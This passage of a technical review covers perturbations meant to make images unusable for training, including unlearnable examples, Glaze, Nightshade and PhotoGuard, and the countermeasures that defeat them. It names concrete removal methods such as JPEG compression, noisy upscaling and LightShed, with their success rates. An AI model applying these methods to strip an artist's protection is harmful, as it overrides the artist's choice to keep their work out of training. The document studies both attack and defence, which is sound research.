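Seven of the twelve methods reduced accuracy to 4 per cent or less. The network was trained without any clean automobiles, so it could learn to recognise the class by the pattern alone. It then misclassifies clean automobiles, which lack the pattern. Liu, Chen and Zhang also found that protecting one class with PIL reduced accuracy on that class but left the others largely unaffected.

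The result depends on the method in ways that tests on fully protected data would not predict. Autoregressive noise held accuracy to 13 per cent when it covered all of CIFAR-10. When only part of the dataset was protected, it gave automobiles no protection, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

After JPEG compression, accuracy on the protected class was between 79 and 95 per cent for all twelve methods. Greyscale conversion was much less reliable, even against error-minimising noise, although it had almost completely restored accuracy when the whole dataset was protected with that noise. Conversion may leave a faint trace of the noise that a model can use to tell one protected class from nine clean ones, but not to separate ten protected classes.

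A protector can use this effect only if they control nearly all the pictures of something, as a company might with a new product. Otherwise, the network could learn from clean images obtained elsewhere.

### Why pretraining weakens the shortcut

Exploiters often start with a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images. This second stage is called fine-tuning.

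A shortcut works because it is easier to learn than the pictured object. A network with random weights has to learn to detect edges, textures and shapes before it can recognise a dog, but it can learn a simple pattern almost at once. A pretrained network already detects edges, textures and shapes, so it may need only small adjustments to connect them with the label "dog", and the pattern is then only slightly easier to learn than the dog, or no easier at all.

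Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested this by replacing the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they replaced more layers. They also found that during training on data with error-minimising noise, the weights of a randomly initialised network barely changed, whereas those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean data.

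The next table compares the two starting points on fully protected CIFAR-10 images. TUE stands for transferable unlearnable examples, GUE is a method that treats the protector and exploiter as players in a game, and BAIT is the team's own method. The pretrained network reached 84.10 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on unprotected images.

| Method | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
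| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

Pretraining alone removed almost all of TUE's protection, although TUE was one of the two older methods that had resisted JPEG-10 best. The score for unprotected images is low compared with the 95 per cent or so that the same kind of network can reach when trained from scratch. Better fine-tuning might therefore change these results in either direction.

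### How BAIT binds patterns to wrong labels

BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) tries to make the pattern stronger evidence than the picture, even for a network that already recognises the picture. It uses one pattern per class, within the usual budget of 8 levels. Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$ with label $y^i$, and $\delta^i$ the pattern for that class. The search solves

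$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(F(x^i+\delta^j;\theta^*),y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(F(x^i+\delta^i;\theta),y^i\big),\quad i\neq j.$$

The right-hand part represents the exploiter, who trains on dog images that carry the dog pattern and the label "dog". On the left, the protector adds the cat pattern to a dog image and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate labels the image "cat". To do this, the pattern must outweigh the dog features the surrogate has learned. The protector uses these mismatched combinations only during the search, and the published images carry their own class's pattern and their true label.

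The surrogate is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In each round, the protector:

1. copies the surrogate and trains the copy for one step on correctly matched images and patterns;
2. uses the copy to improve the mismatched patterns, so that they still work after the network has learned a little more;
3. trains the surrogate itself on images with the updated patterns.

The wrong labels get harder as the search goes on, starting with the wrong classes to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then random ones, and finally those with the lowest probability. The fine-tuned network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68 per cent with only the first stage and 14.40 per cent with all three.

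BAIT's advantage does not come mainly from its pretrained surrogate. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the older methods the same surrogate, accuracy was still 60 per cent for error-minimising noise, 83 for TUE and 56 for REM. BAIT was almost as effective with a randomly initialised surrogate, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 rising only from 20.77 to 22.83 per cent.

The patterns also kept some of their effect on different data. Patterns computed on CIFAR-10 and added to a dataset of 102 kinds of flower limited a pretrained network to 25 per cent accuracy, compared with 44 to 48 per cent for five older methods.

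### BAIT under JPEG compression

Li, Xu and colleagues compressed the protected CIFAR-10 images before fine-tuning the pretrained ResNet-18.

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | Error-minimising | LSP | GUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82.64 | 68.22 | 55.47 | 60.94 | 15.91 |
| 80 | 82.13 | 69.09 | 57.24 | 65.59 | 16.47 |
| 70 | 81.08 | 69.23 | 59.56 | 66.73 | 16.70 |
| 60 | 80.58 | 69.13 | 61.43 | 66.86 | 16.96 |
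| 50 | 80.03 | 69.91 | 63.48 | 68.39 | 17.12 |
| 40 | 79.19 | 71.32 | 63.84 | 69.18 | 18.93 |
| 30 | 77.77 | 73.47 | 64.86 | 70.11 | 20.41 |
| 20 | 75.64 | 74.18 | 68.53 | 72.33 | 27.48 |
| 10 | 73.95 | 74.46 | 71.00 | 72.88 | 68.08 |

BAIT's protection is stable down to JPEG quality 30 but fails almost completely between 20 and 10, where accuracy rises to within 6 points of the unprotected score. FUSE also weakened most between these two settings, where rounding is coarser and noise can move far fewer coefficients away from zero.

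GUE, by contrast, protected images much less well after compression. It was the strongest of the older methods on uncompressed images, but compression at quality 90, which most people would not notice, raised accuracy from 23 to 61 per cent.

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that BAIT's failure at quality 10 matters little because compression that strong visibly damages the pictures. But the exploiter needs the compressed copies only for training, not for viewing. Training on them gives accuracy 16 points lower than training on unprotected, uncompressed images. That loss may deter an exploiter who needs a good model, but it is far less protection than BAIT gives without compression, where accuracy is 14.40 per cent.

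The paper's other countermeasures are three common augmentations: blanking out part of each image, pasting in part of another, and blending two images. Accuracy stayed at 21 per cent or less with each. Orthogonal projection would be a more demanding test, because it targets patterns that all images of a class share.

### Partial protection of data for pretrained models

Protecting only part of a dataset helps the protector even less when the exploiter has a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues protected 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 and compared the result with fine-tuning on only the clean 10 per cent, which gave 67.57 per cent accuracy.

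| Protected images added to the clean tenth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.57 |
| BAIT | 71.88 |
| GUE | 74.50 |
| LSP | 74.91 |
| Error-minimising noise | 77.28 |
| REM | 79.81 |
| TUE | 82.97 |

With TUE, accuracy was about a point below the 84.10 per cent reached with a fully clean dataset, so the protected images were nearly as useful as clean ones. Even with BAIT, which allowed the smallest gain, the protected images added 4 points. The earlier finding that protected images add almost nothing therefore does not hold for older methods once the network is pretrained.

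### Frozen layers and noise that can pass through them

An exploiter can strengthen the effect of pretraining by freezing some layers, which means leaving their weights unchanged during fine-tuning. Freezing also saves computation. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tried freezing different combinations of the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

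| Training images | Random start, nothing frozen | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| REM | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Freezing the early blocks helped the exploiter far more than freezing the late ones. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures. During training they can adapt to the added pattern and amplify it, but frozen layers keep responding mainly to the features of ordinary photographs. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that clean and protected versions of an image produced almost identical signals in the frozen early layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. The frozen layers weakened the protective noise, which had relatively more of its strength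 in the middle and high frequencies than natural images do.

Like JPEG, frozen layers apply a fixed filter that favours the content of natural pictures, and training cannot adapt it to the noise.

Noise computed for one particular set of pretrained weights held accuracy to about 28 per cent when the exploiter used the same weights, but accuracy rose to 45 per cent or more with other weights. A protector can rarely know which weights the exploiter will choose.

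Wang, Ni and colleagues therefore developed Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC). It resembles error-minimising noise but adds a penalty while the surrogate trains:

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert G\big(g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-G\big(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\big\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the output of the surrogate's early layers, and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of a frozen reference network. The Gram matrix $G$ records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together. The penalty is small when the surrogate's early layers respond to the protected image much as the reference network responds to the clean one. This prevents the surrogate from tuning those layers to the noise, so the noise must pass through ordinary early layers and affect the later ones.

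The next table compares SSC on CIFAR-10 with the best of seven older methods in each setting. All the pretrained networks had frozen early layers. In the last row, extra classifiers attached to the early layers during pretraining made those layers carry more information about the pictured object.

| Exploiter's starting point | Best older method | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.83 | 12.34 |
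| Pretrained on ImageNet | 46.88 | 32.96 |
| Pretrained on Tiny ImageNet | 32.75 | 22.68 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 49.82 | 38.27 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-100 with extra early classifiers | 56.23 | 47.17 |

SSC did better than the older methods with every pretrained network, but it did not stop the networks from learning. When Wang, Ni and colleagues gave the extra classifiers more weight, accuracy with SSC rose to 55.29 per cent. BAIT is not among the seven older methods, and the experiments did not test JPEG compression. Noise that gets through the early layers of a pretrained network might also survive compression, but this would need to be tested.

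### A test on CLIP

CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. It can recognise many objects without fine-tuning by comparing a picture with a written description of each class. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CLIP on protected CIFAR-10 images, training only the last block of the image network and the layer that combines its outputs.

| Fine-tuning images | Unfiltered | Low-pass filter |
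|---|---|---|
| None | 79.21 | 75.63 |
| Unprotected | 90.52 | 88.73 |
| TUE | 90.49 | 88.65 |
| LSP | 90.44 | 88.66 |
| Error-minimising noise | 90.19 | 87.33 |
| GUE | 89.69 | 88.41 |
| Provably unlearnable examples | 89.63 | 87.27 |
| FUSE | 86.24 | 82.67 |

Without the filter, each of the five earlier methods lowered the exploiter's accuracy by less than 1 point compared with fine-tuning on clean images. FUSE, the team's own noise that works at every frequency, lowered it by 4.28 points. Fine-tuning on FUSE images still raised accuracy by 7 points, more than half of the 11 points that clean images would have added. A randomly initialised network trained on the same FUSE images reaches only 9.41 per cent accuracy.

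The test puts the protector at a disadvantage, because most of CLIP stayed frozen and CLIP could already recognise all ten classes. The noise might do more damage if the exploiter trained the whole network, or if the images showed things CLIP could not already recognise.

### Models trained for other tasks

Exploiters may also want the images for tasks other than classification. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset with several kinds of label for each image. One network learned at once to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions. Existing unlearnable examples, including error-minimising noise, had little effect on any of the four tasks. Even scene classification, the kind of task such noise is designed for, suffered no clear loss. The paper presents these results as charts and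 describes the differences from clean training as close to random variation.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks, which pull the shared weights in different directions. The type of label may also matter. A pattern that identifies a class does not show how far away each part of a room is, so the network has to learn from the image itself to estimate depth. Scene classification can then use the same features, much as if the network had been pretrained.

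They also propose a measure of unlearnability that doesn't depend on test accuracy. For the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer, they find the largest change in the training loss that a small shift $v$ can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|.$$

Weights count as learnable if this change exceeds a threshold. The "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable weight groups during training, divided by the number for clean data, so a low value should mean strong protection. For error-minimising noise it was 0.187. JPEG raised it to 0.373, and blanking out random squares of the images raised it to 0.470. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, however, JPEG restored accuracy to 82 per cent, while blanking out squares left it at 21 per cent. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which countermeasure will help an exploiter.

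Protection does sometimes carry over to another task. Li, Xu and colleagues added BAIT patterns computed on CIFAR-10 to a dataset for segmentation, in which a network outlines each object and names its class. They report results for five classes. BAIT lowered the overlap between the marked and true regions from 81 to 40 per cent for aeroplanes and by 21 to 24 points for birds, boats and bottles, but raised it from 36 to 49 per cent for bicycles. This kind of segmentation still depends on class labels, which may be why a classification shortcut affects it more than it affects depth estimation. UnSeg, which was designed for segmentation, lowered the overlap in all five classes, and by more than BAIT did, but whoever protects the images would have to foresee that use before publishing them.

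## Compression against Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools

Artists who perturb their work usually worry less about classifiers than about image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions. Anyone can fine-tune a generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Researchers at the University of Chicago offer two free tools, Glaze and Nightshade, to prevent such use or make it costly. People have downloaded them more than 8.8 million times, according to the website of LightShed, a project that set out to defeat them. Neither tool relies on a shortcut to a class label, so JPEG's success against such shortcuts doesn't mean it will also defeat these tools.

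### What the tools disrupt

Glaze disguises an artist's style. According to Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the software picks a second style moderately different from the artist's own and makes a hidden copy of the picture in that style. It then changes the original slightly, so that a network's internal description of it moves towards that of the copy while people see almost no difference. The Glaze team gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model might represent as an abstract painting like Jackson Pollock's. A generator fine-tuned on such portraits should produce the wrong style.

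Nightshade alters pictures of one thing, such as dogs, so that a network's description of them moves towards that of another, such as cats. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the developers' example, a picture of a cow in a field that a model interprets as a leather purse in the grass. Martin and colleagues note that a few dozen altered pictures can noticeably distort a concept, because many concepts have few pictures even in huge training sets. The damage also spreads to related words, for example from "dog" to "wolf" and "puppy". Nightshade does not hide an artist's style, so the Nightshade (2024) download page advises artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures that carry Nightshade without Glaze.

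Mist and Anti-DreamBooth disrupt fine-tuning on a few pictures, and PhotoGuard is a protection against people who use a generator to edit someone else's photograph. These tools exploit the way Stable Diffusion handles pictures. An encoder $E$ first reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each, called the latent. During training, the program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent, and a second network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to predict that noise. A protector can target the encoder by making the latent resemble that of an unrelated picture $x'$:

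$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x')\big\rVert^2.$$

Or the protector can make the denoiser's predictions as bad as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises, so a higher $t$ means more noise and less of the picture. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that Glaze and Mist target the encoder and Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser.

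The number of pictures also differs from classifier training. In the earlier rounding example, a shift of 10 in one coefficient survived JPEG-10 on average across 5,000 pictures of dogs, with a typical error of 0.3. People often fine-tune a generator on only 5 to 20 pictures. For 5 pictures the same formula gives an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{10\times45}{5}}\approx9.5,$$

which is almost as large as the shift itself. A faint pattern shared by all of an artist's pictures would therefore survive far less reliably. But these tools compute a separate change for each picture and spread it over many coefficients, so the formula can't predict how much protection JPEG removes.

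### Light compression against PhotoGuard

Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) reported an early test in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*. They used Stable Diffusion to edit a photograph of a dog to show it standing in heavy rain. The edit worked on the original photograph, but when the photograph was protected by PhotoGuard, the result no longer showed the same dog. After they compressed the protected version as a JPEG at quality 65, the edit worked again.

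PhotoGuard has one version that targets the encoder and another that targets the whole generation process. The encoder version lost its effect somewhere between JPEG quality 95 and 85, and the other between 85 and 75. Most people would not notice the compression at these settings. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that images can even be compressed by accident, such as when a computer saves screenshots as JPEG files. Their evidence is a few example pictures rather than a success rate over many, but light JPEG compression alone seems to be enough to defeat PhotoGuard.

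Gaussian blurring, rotating and flipping the protected photographs did not help overcome the protection. If the protection had consisted mainly of fine detail, blurring should have weakened it too, although strong blurring also destroys much of the picture.

Rounding doesn't fully explain the result either. PhotoGuard's limit of 0.1 corresponds to at least 12 levels per pixel value on either common pixel scale. If a change of that size were equal in all three colour channels and spread evenly over the wave patterns, it would exceed half a rounding step for more than 40 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 85. JPEG therefore probably disturbs the finely tuned pattern without erasing it. That is enough to defeat PhotoGuard because, like an adversarial example, it has to mislead a trained model with one particular picture.

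### Learning a new word from protected pictures

Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new word without changing the generator itself. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, until the word produces the object shown in a few example pictures. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) protected such pictures with six kinds of perturbation, which did not include Glaze or Nightshade. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by up to about 16 levels, twice the usual limit. Two of the six, the encoder attack (EA) and diffusion attack (DA), are PhotoGuard's methods. The other four use ADM or SDS, two ways of computing noise that raises (+) or lowers (−) the denoiser's error. The code for EA and ADM+ came from Mist.

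Styborski and colleagues compressed the protected pictures at quality 25. Before compression, most pixel values had been raised or lowered by nearly the allowed limit, so a chart of the changes had two peaks. Afterwards, the differences from the clean picture formed a single bell-shaped peak around zero. They conclude that random compression errors had replaced the carefully computed noise.

The rounding steps make this plausible. At quality 25, half a step equals the corresponding entry in the standard brightness table. A perturbation of 16 levels spread evenly over the 64 wave patterns moves each coefficient by 16, which exceeds half a step for only eight of them. But a chart of sizes doesn't show how the remaining differences are arranged, so part of the protective pattern could still be there.

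In the latent, the perturbations upset the normal balance between coarse and fine detail. ADM+ strengthened the high frequencies, whereas ADM− and EA weakened them. Compression brought all three closer to the balance found in clean images, the kind the generator was trained on.

The team's own countermeasure, Safe-Zone Training, adds two changes to the training:

- It counts only the errors in the region that shows the object. The perturbations cover the whole picture and draw the training towards the background.
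- It trains only on latents with a lot of noise. When a latent is almost pure noise, the denoiser can do well by returning its input, whatever the picture. A protector who tries to raise the denoiser's error therefore gains little at high noise levels, and the search puts most of the perturbation's effect at lower ones.

The generator then produced 120 pictures for each object, and Styborski and colleagues used a separate image network to compare them with the clean training pictures. The table shows the average similarity on CustomConcept101, a collection made for testing this kind of training. Higher values mean a closer match.

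| Training pictures | No countermeasure | JPEG-25 | Object region only | JPEG-25 and object region | Safe-Zone Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ADM+ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ADM− | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SDS+ | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| SDS− | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| EA | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
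| DA | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Average of the six | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Three of the perturbations cut similarity to 0.10. On a smaller set of clean pictures, a word scored 0.11 after very brief, slow training, so 0.10 means the generator had learned almost nothing about the object.

JPEG alone raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.37, nearly two-thirds of the way to the score for clean pictures. It lowered the score for clean pictures by only 0.01. It also did better than three specialised cleaning methods, which averaged between 0.19 and 0.26, but it did not fully restore quality for any of the six perturbations.

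Safe-Zone Training had an average score of 0.46, the same as ordinary training on clean pictures. Most of its advantage over JPEG came from concentrating on the object. Restricting training to noisy latents added only another 0.01. Without the method's other two parts, this restriction lowered the score for three of the six perturbations.

These results may not hold for an artist's style, which fills the whole picture and leaves no separate object to focus on. An exploiter might still manage without focusing on an object, since JPEG combined with only the restriction to noisy latents averaged 0.43. But the experiments used objects, and a generator could learn an object's shape while missing the brushwork.

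Compression at quality 85 was enough to undo PhotoGuard's encoder attack in the editing experiment, but in the textual inversion experiment even quality 25 raised similarity only to 0.33. Although the two experiments used different settings and measures, the contrast fits the earlier point that a perturbation too weak to mislead a finished model can still interfere with training.

### Glaze in a user study

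Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that when the Glaze team introduced the tool, it tested JPEG at only three quality settings, all between 10 and 20. Compression that harsh can damage pictures so much that a generator fine-tuned on them produces poor images, and a viewer may then attribute the poor results to Glaze instead of the compression. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest testing qualities between 65 and 95.

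The Glaze team also tried JPEG followed by an upscaling model, which redraws a picture at higher resolution, and reported that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues found a weakness in this test: the upscaling model exaggerated the blocky traces that JPEG leaves instead of removing them. They therefore replaced JPEG with random noise, which the model had learned to handle during training. They call this combination noisy upscaling.

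They tried it and three other cleaning methods on Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts. Five people compared each result with a picture from a generator fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the generator trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50 per cent means the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked very well.

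With noisy upscaling, the median success rate was above 40 per cent for each of the three tools. The rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2 per cent) as for contemporary ones (43.5 per cent), so the method did not depend on the generator already knowing the style. An exploiter who tried all four methods and kept the best picture for each prompt did even better, but had four attempts instead of one.

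Glaze also performed poorly when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred 30 per cent of the pictures from a generator trained on images with Glaze intact, whereas the original Glaze evaluation implied a rate of at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small variations in the fine-tuning software, which artists cannot control.

The raters were online workers because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter because they may buy the imitations, but trained viewers might have noticed more differences. The rate for a single artist is based on only 50 judgements of quality and 50 of style, so gaps of a few points mean little. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and some kept much more than the median.

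The study shows that an exploiter with freely available software can bypass Glaze 1.1.1 much of the time. Plain JPEG was not one of the four methods, so the study does not establish whether compression is enough to do this.

### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze team says on its website that screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise do not break the protection. It explains that Glaze is something like an extra dimension of the picture that models detect and people don't, rather than a watermark or hidden message. The site gives no measurements to support this explanation. The claim about noise conflicts with Hönig and colleagues' finding that noise alone considerably weakened the three tools they tested.

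Findings by Martin and colleagues give some reason to expect Glaze and Nightshade to resist compression. Both tools were found to add strength mainly along the frequency directions where the picture is already strong, instead of scattering noise over all frequencies. JPEG tends to preserve small shifts there on average, as the rounding calculation showed, but what survives might still be too weak or too distorted to mislead a generator.

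Even if Glaze withstands ordinary compression, it may not withstand a determined exploiter. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between routine processing, such as recompression by a website, and countermeasures designed to remove the protection. They write that claims of protection most often fail against such countermeasures.

In a note replying to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the method replaces much of the artist's detail with detail generated by a model, so removing more of the protection also removes more of the style. It said that this damage is worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art, and that pictures with smooth areas and clear, flat colours are more vulnerable to the method, especially in styles that generators can already imitate well, such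 as anime. After receiving the original code for noisy upscaling, the team added that this code produced better pictures than the team's own version had.

The Glaze team responded with Glaze 2.1, which they describe in a note as version 2.0 with short-term tweaks for more resistance to noisy upscaling. They show the effect in example pictures but give no success rates, and they mention no change aimed at JPEG. Hönig and colleagues reply that the update does not help pictures already published with protection from older versions.

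The Glaze team warns on its website that a future algorithm could overcome the tool and leave previously treated pictures unprotected. It also says that Glaze does little or nothing for styles already in a generator's original training data, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's.

The two sides disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to update the software and treat their pictures again. The comparison is only partly right, because a newly treated picture does not replace the copies that others have saved. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tool will publish work they would otherwise have held back. For an artist who would post the pictures anyway, using Glaze takes some time and slightly reduces image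 quality, but it may deter a careless imitator. Relying on Glaze is much riskier for an artist who would not post the pictures without it.

### Detecting and removing known perturbations

Glaze and Nightshade are free, so an attacker can run them on any pictures and study what they add. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures processed this way to train a model that recognises the typical perturbations, estimates the one in a given picture and removes it. The Glaze team keeps its source code private to make attacks harder, but this approach needs only the tool's output.

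LightShed recognised 99.98 per cent of pictures altered with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on pictures without it. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed effectively removed Nightshade's changes and worked against Glaze. A single model could recognise several kinds of protection.

Detection alone may be enough for a company that trains a large model, since it can leave out the pictures that LightShed flags. Nightshade would then fail to damage the model, but an artist who only wanted to keep the pictures out of the training set would have succeeded.

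Martin and colleagues found that applying one protection after another made the result easier to detect. This is a drawback for artists who follow the advice to combine Nightshade with Glaze.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, had less success with LightShed. They used it to clean Mist-protected pictures of cats, then generated new cats from the cleaned pictures by textual inversion. In more than 85 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred cats from a generator that had learned from unprotected pictures. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. However, raters showed no significant preference for the cats generated from unprotected pictures over those generated from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. LightShed may therefore have scored poorly because it damaged the pictures rather than because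 the protection survived.

The study mainly tested general-purpose models that redraw a picture according to a written instruction and need no examples of the protection. The team fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had another network identify the style of the results. Van Gogh was among its top three predictions for 1.3 per cent of the pictures when the paintings had not been cleaned, and for 74.6 per cent after a model called FLUX had redrawn them. But he was the top prediction for only 4.1 per cent, and the comparison has no figure for unprotected paintings, so it's hard to say how complete the recovery was.

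Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether protection could be adapted to survive the cleaning model. They took 17 portraits whose protection against face manipulation they had already removed, and recomputed the protection with the cleaning model included in the optimisation. The model still removed it from 83 per cent of them. This was a small test of one tool, but including the countermeasure in the optimisation also did not help in the first attempts to make unlearnable examples withstand JPEG-10.

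### Versions without a JPEG test

In November 2026 the Glaze website offered version 2.2 for Windows. The announcement mentions support for new Nvidia graphics cards but no change to the protection. Nightshade's download page lists version 1.0.2, a bug fix from April 2024, as its latest release.

Hönig et al., Styborski et al. and Pleimling et al. did not test plain JPEG on Glaze 2.1 or 2.2, or on any version of Nightshade. PhotoGuard's failure under light compression is weak evidence about Glaze, because PhotoGuard has to work on a finished model, while Glaze has to affect training. The textual-inversion results are more relevant because EA targets the encoder, as Glaze does, and EA kept part of its effect at quality 25. But Glaze moves a picture towards another style, which is a smaller change than moving it towards an unrelated image, and nobody knows how much of that change a generator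 would still learn after compression.

A direct test of Glaze would be fairly easy. Researchers could save protected and unprotected pictures at several JPEG quality settings between 65 and 95, fine-tune a generator on each set, and ask artists to compare the results. Comparing sets saved at the same quality would separate the loss of protection from the damage JPEG does to the style. Nightshade would be harder to test, because its effect depends on how many altered pictures of a concept end up in a much larger training set.

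## What image owners can expect from perturbations

How well a perturbation protects a picture depends on how the exploiter handles the file. Some exploiters train on images as they find them, others routinely resize and recompress every image without checking for protection, and others know about the protection and try to remove it. Zhang and colleagues grade protection methods on nearly the same three levels, and find that researchers have tested most methods mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

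### Platforms compress images before anyone scrapes them

Many platforms re-encode pictures to save space, so an exploiter who trains on files as found usually doesn't get the file the protector uploaded. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms do not disclose what they do to images. Researchers therefore upload pictures, download them and measure the difference. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) did this in *TrueFake* with 60,000 pictures on each of three platforms.

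| Platform | JPEG quality | Pictures it shrinks | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | Wider than 720 pixels | 4.2 levels |
| X | 87 | Wider than 1,200 pixels | 3.0 levels |
| Telegram | 85 | Taller than 800 pixels | 3.9 levels |

The last column is the square root of the average squared error in *TrueFake*. These changes are about as large as the ones the protector makes. LSP (linearly separable perturbations) changes each value by about 4.6 levels, and FUSE, the noise that works at every frequency, changes it by under 3.

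Older measurements are similar. In *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (2018), Chuman, Iida and colleagues found that Facebook used quality factors of 71 to 85 and Twitter, now X, used 85. Both sites also halved the colour resolution when they recompressed a picture. Tumblr and Flickr did not recompress pictures. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) reported that Instagram scaled large pictures to 1,350 by 1,080 pixels and WhatsApp scaled them to 1,600 by 900. Any of these settings may have changed since.

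Pictures lose more detail as people repost them. Guillaro and colleagues collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral pictures. Most of the JPEG copies had a quality factor between about 70 and 95, and roughly half of all the copies were cropped. An ordinary picture has probably been reposted fewer times than a viral one.

These settings are much milder than the quality factor of 10 that undoes most older protections. Assuming the standard brightness table, the largest rounding step at quality 61, Facebook's lowest, is 94. A perturbation within the usual budget can move any single brightness coefficient by at least 52.5, which is more than half that step (47). The protector can therefore still change any single brightness coefficient after rounding at every measured platform setting, although noise spread over many coefficients may be too weak to survive.

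Liu, Chen and Zhang tested whether several methods survive JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, at quality factors in the platforms' range. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent. SEP (self-ensemble protection) computes its noise from several versions of the surrogate saved during training.

| Training images | No compression | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 91.45 | 90.99 | 88.61 | 89.74 | 89.43 |
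| LSP | 23.92 | 26.17 | 31.74 | 29.94 | 33.10 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82 | 25.75 | 34.04 | 44.15 | 51.58 |
| SEP | 8.94 | 12.18 | 49.66 | 64.09 | 76.46 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.57 | 53.53 | 69.36 | 79.61 | 84.66 |
| REM | 23.24 | 67.21 | 79.92 | 81.64 | 81.22 |

Posting a picture could remove most of the protection that REM (robust error-minimising noise) and autoregressive noise provide. SEP is the strongest of the five without compression, but it loses much of its effect between JPEG quality 90 and 80, the range in which X and Telegram compress images. LSP, FUSE and BAIT, a newer method that binds patterns to wrong labels, all hold up well.

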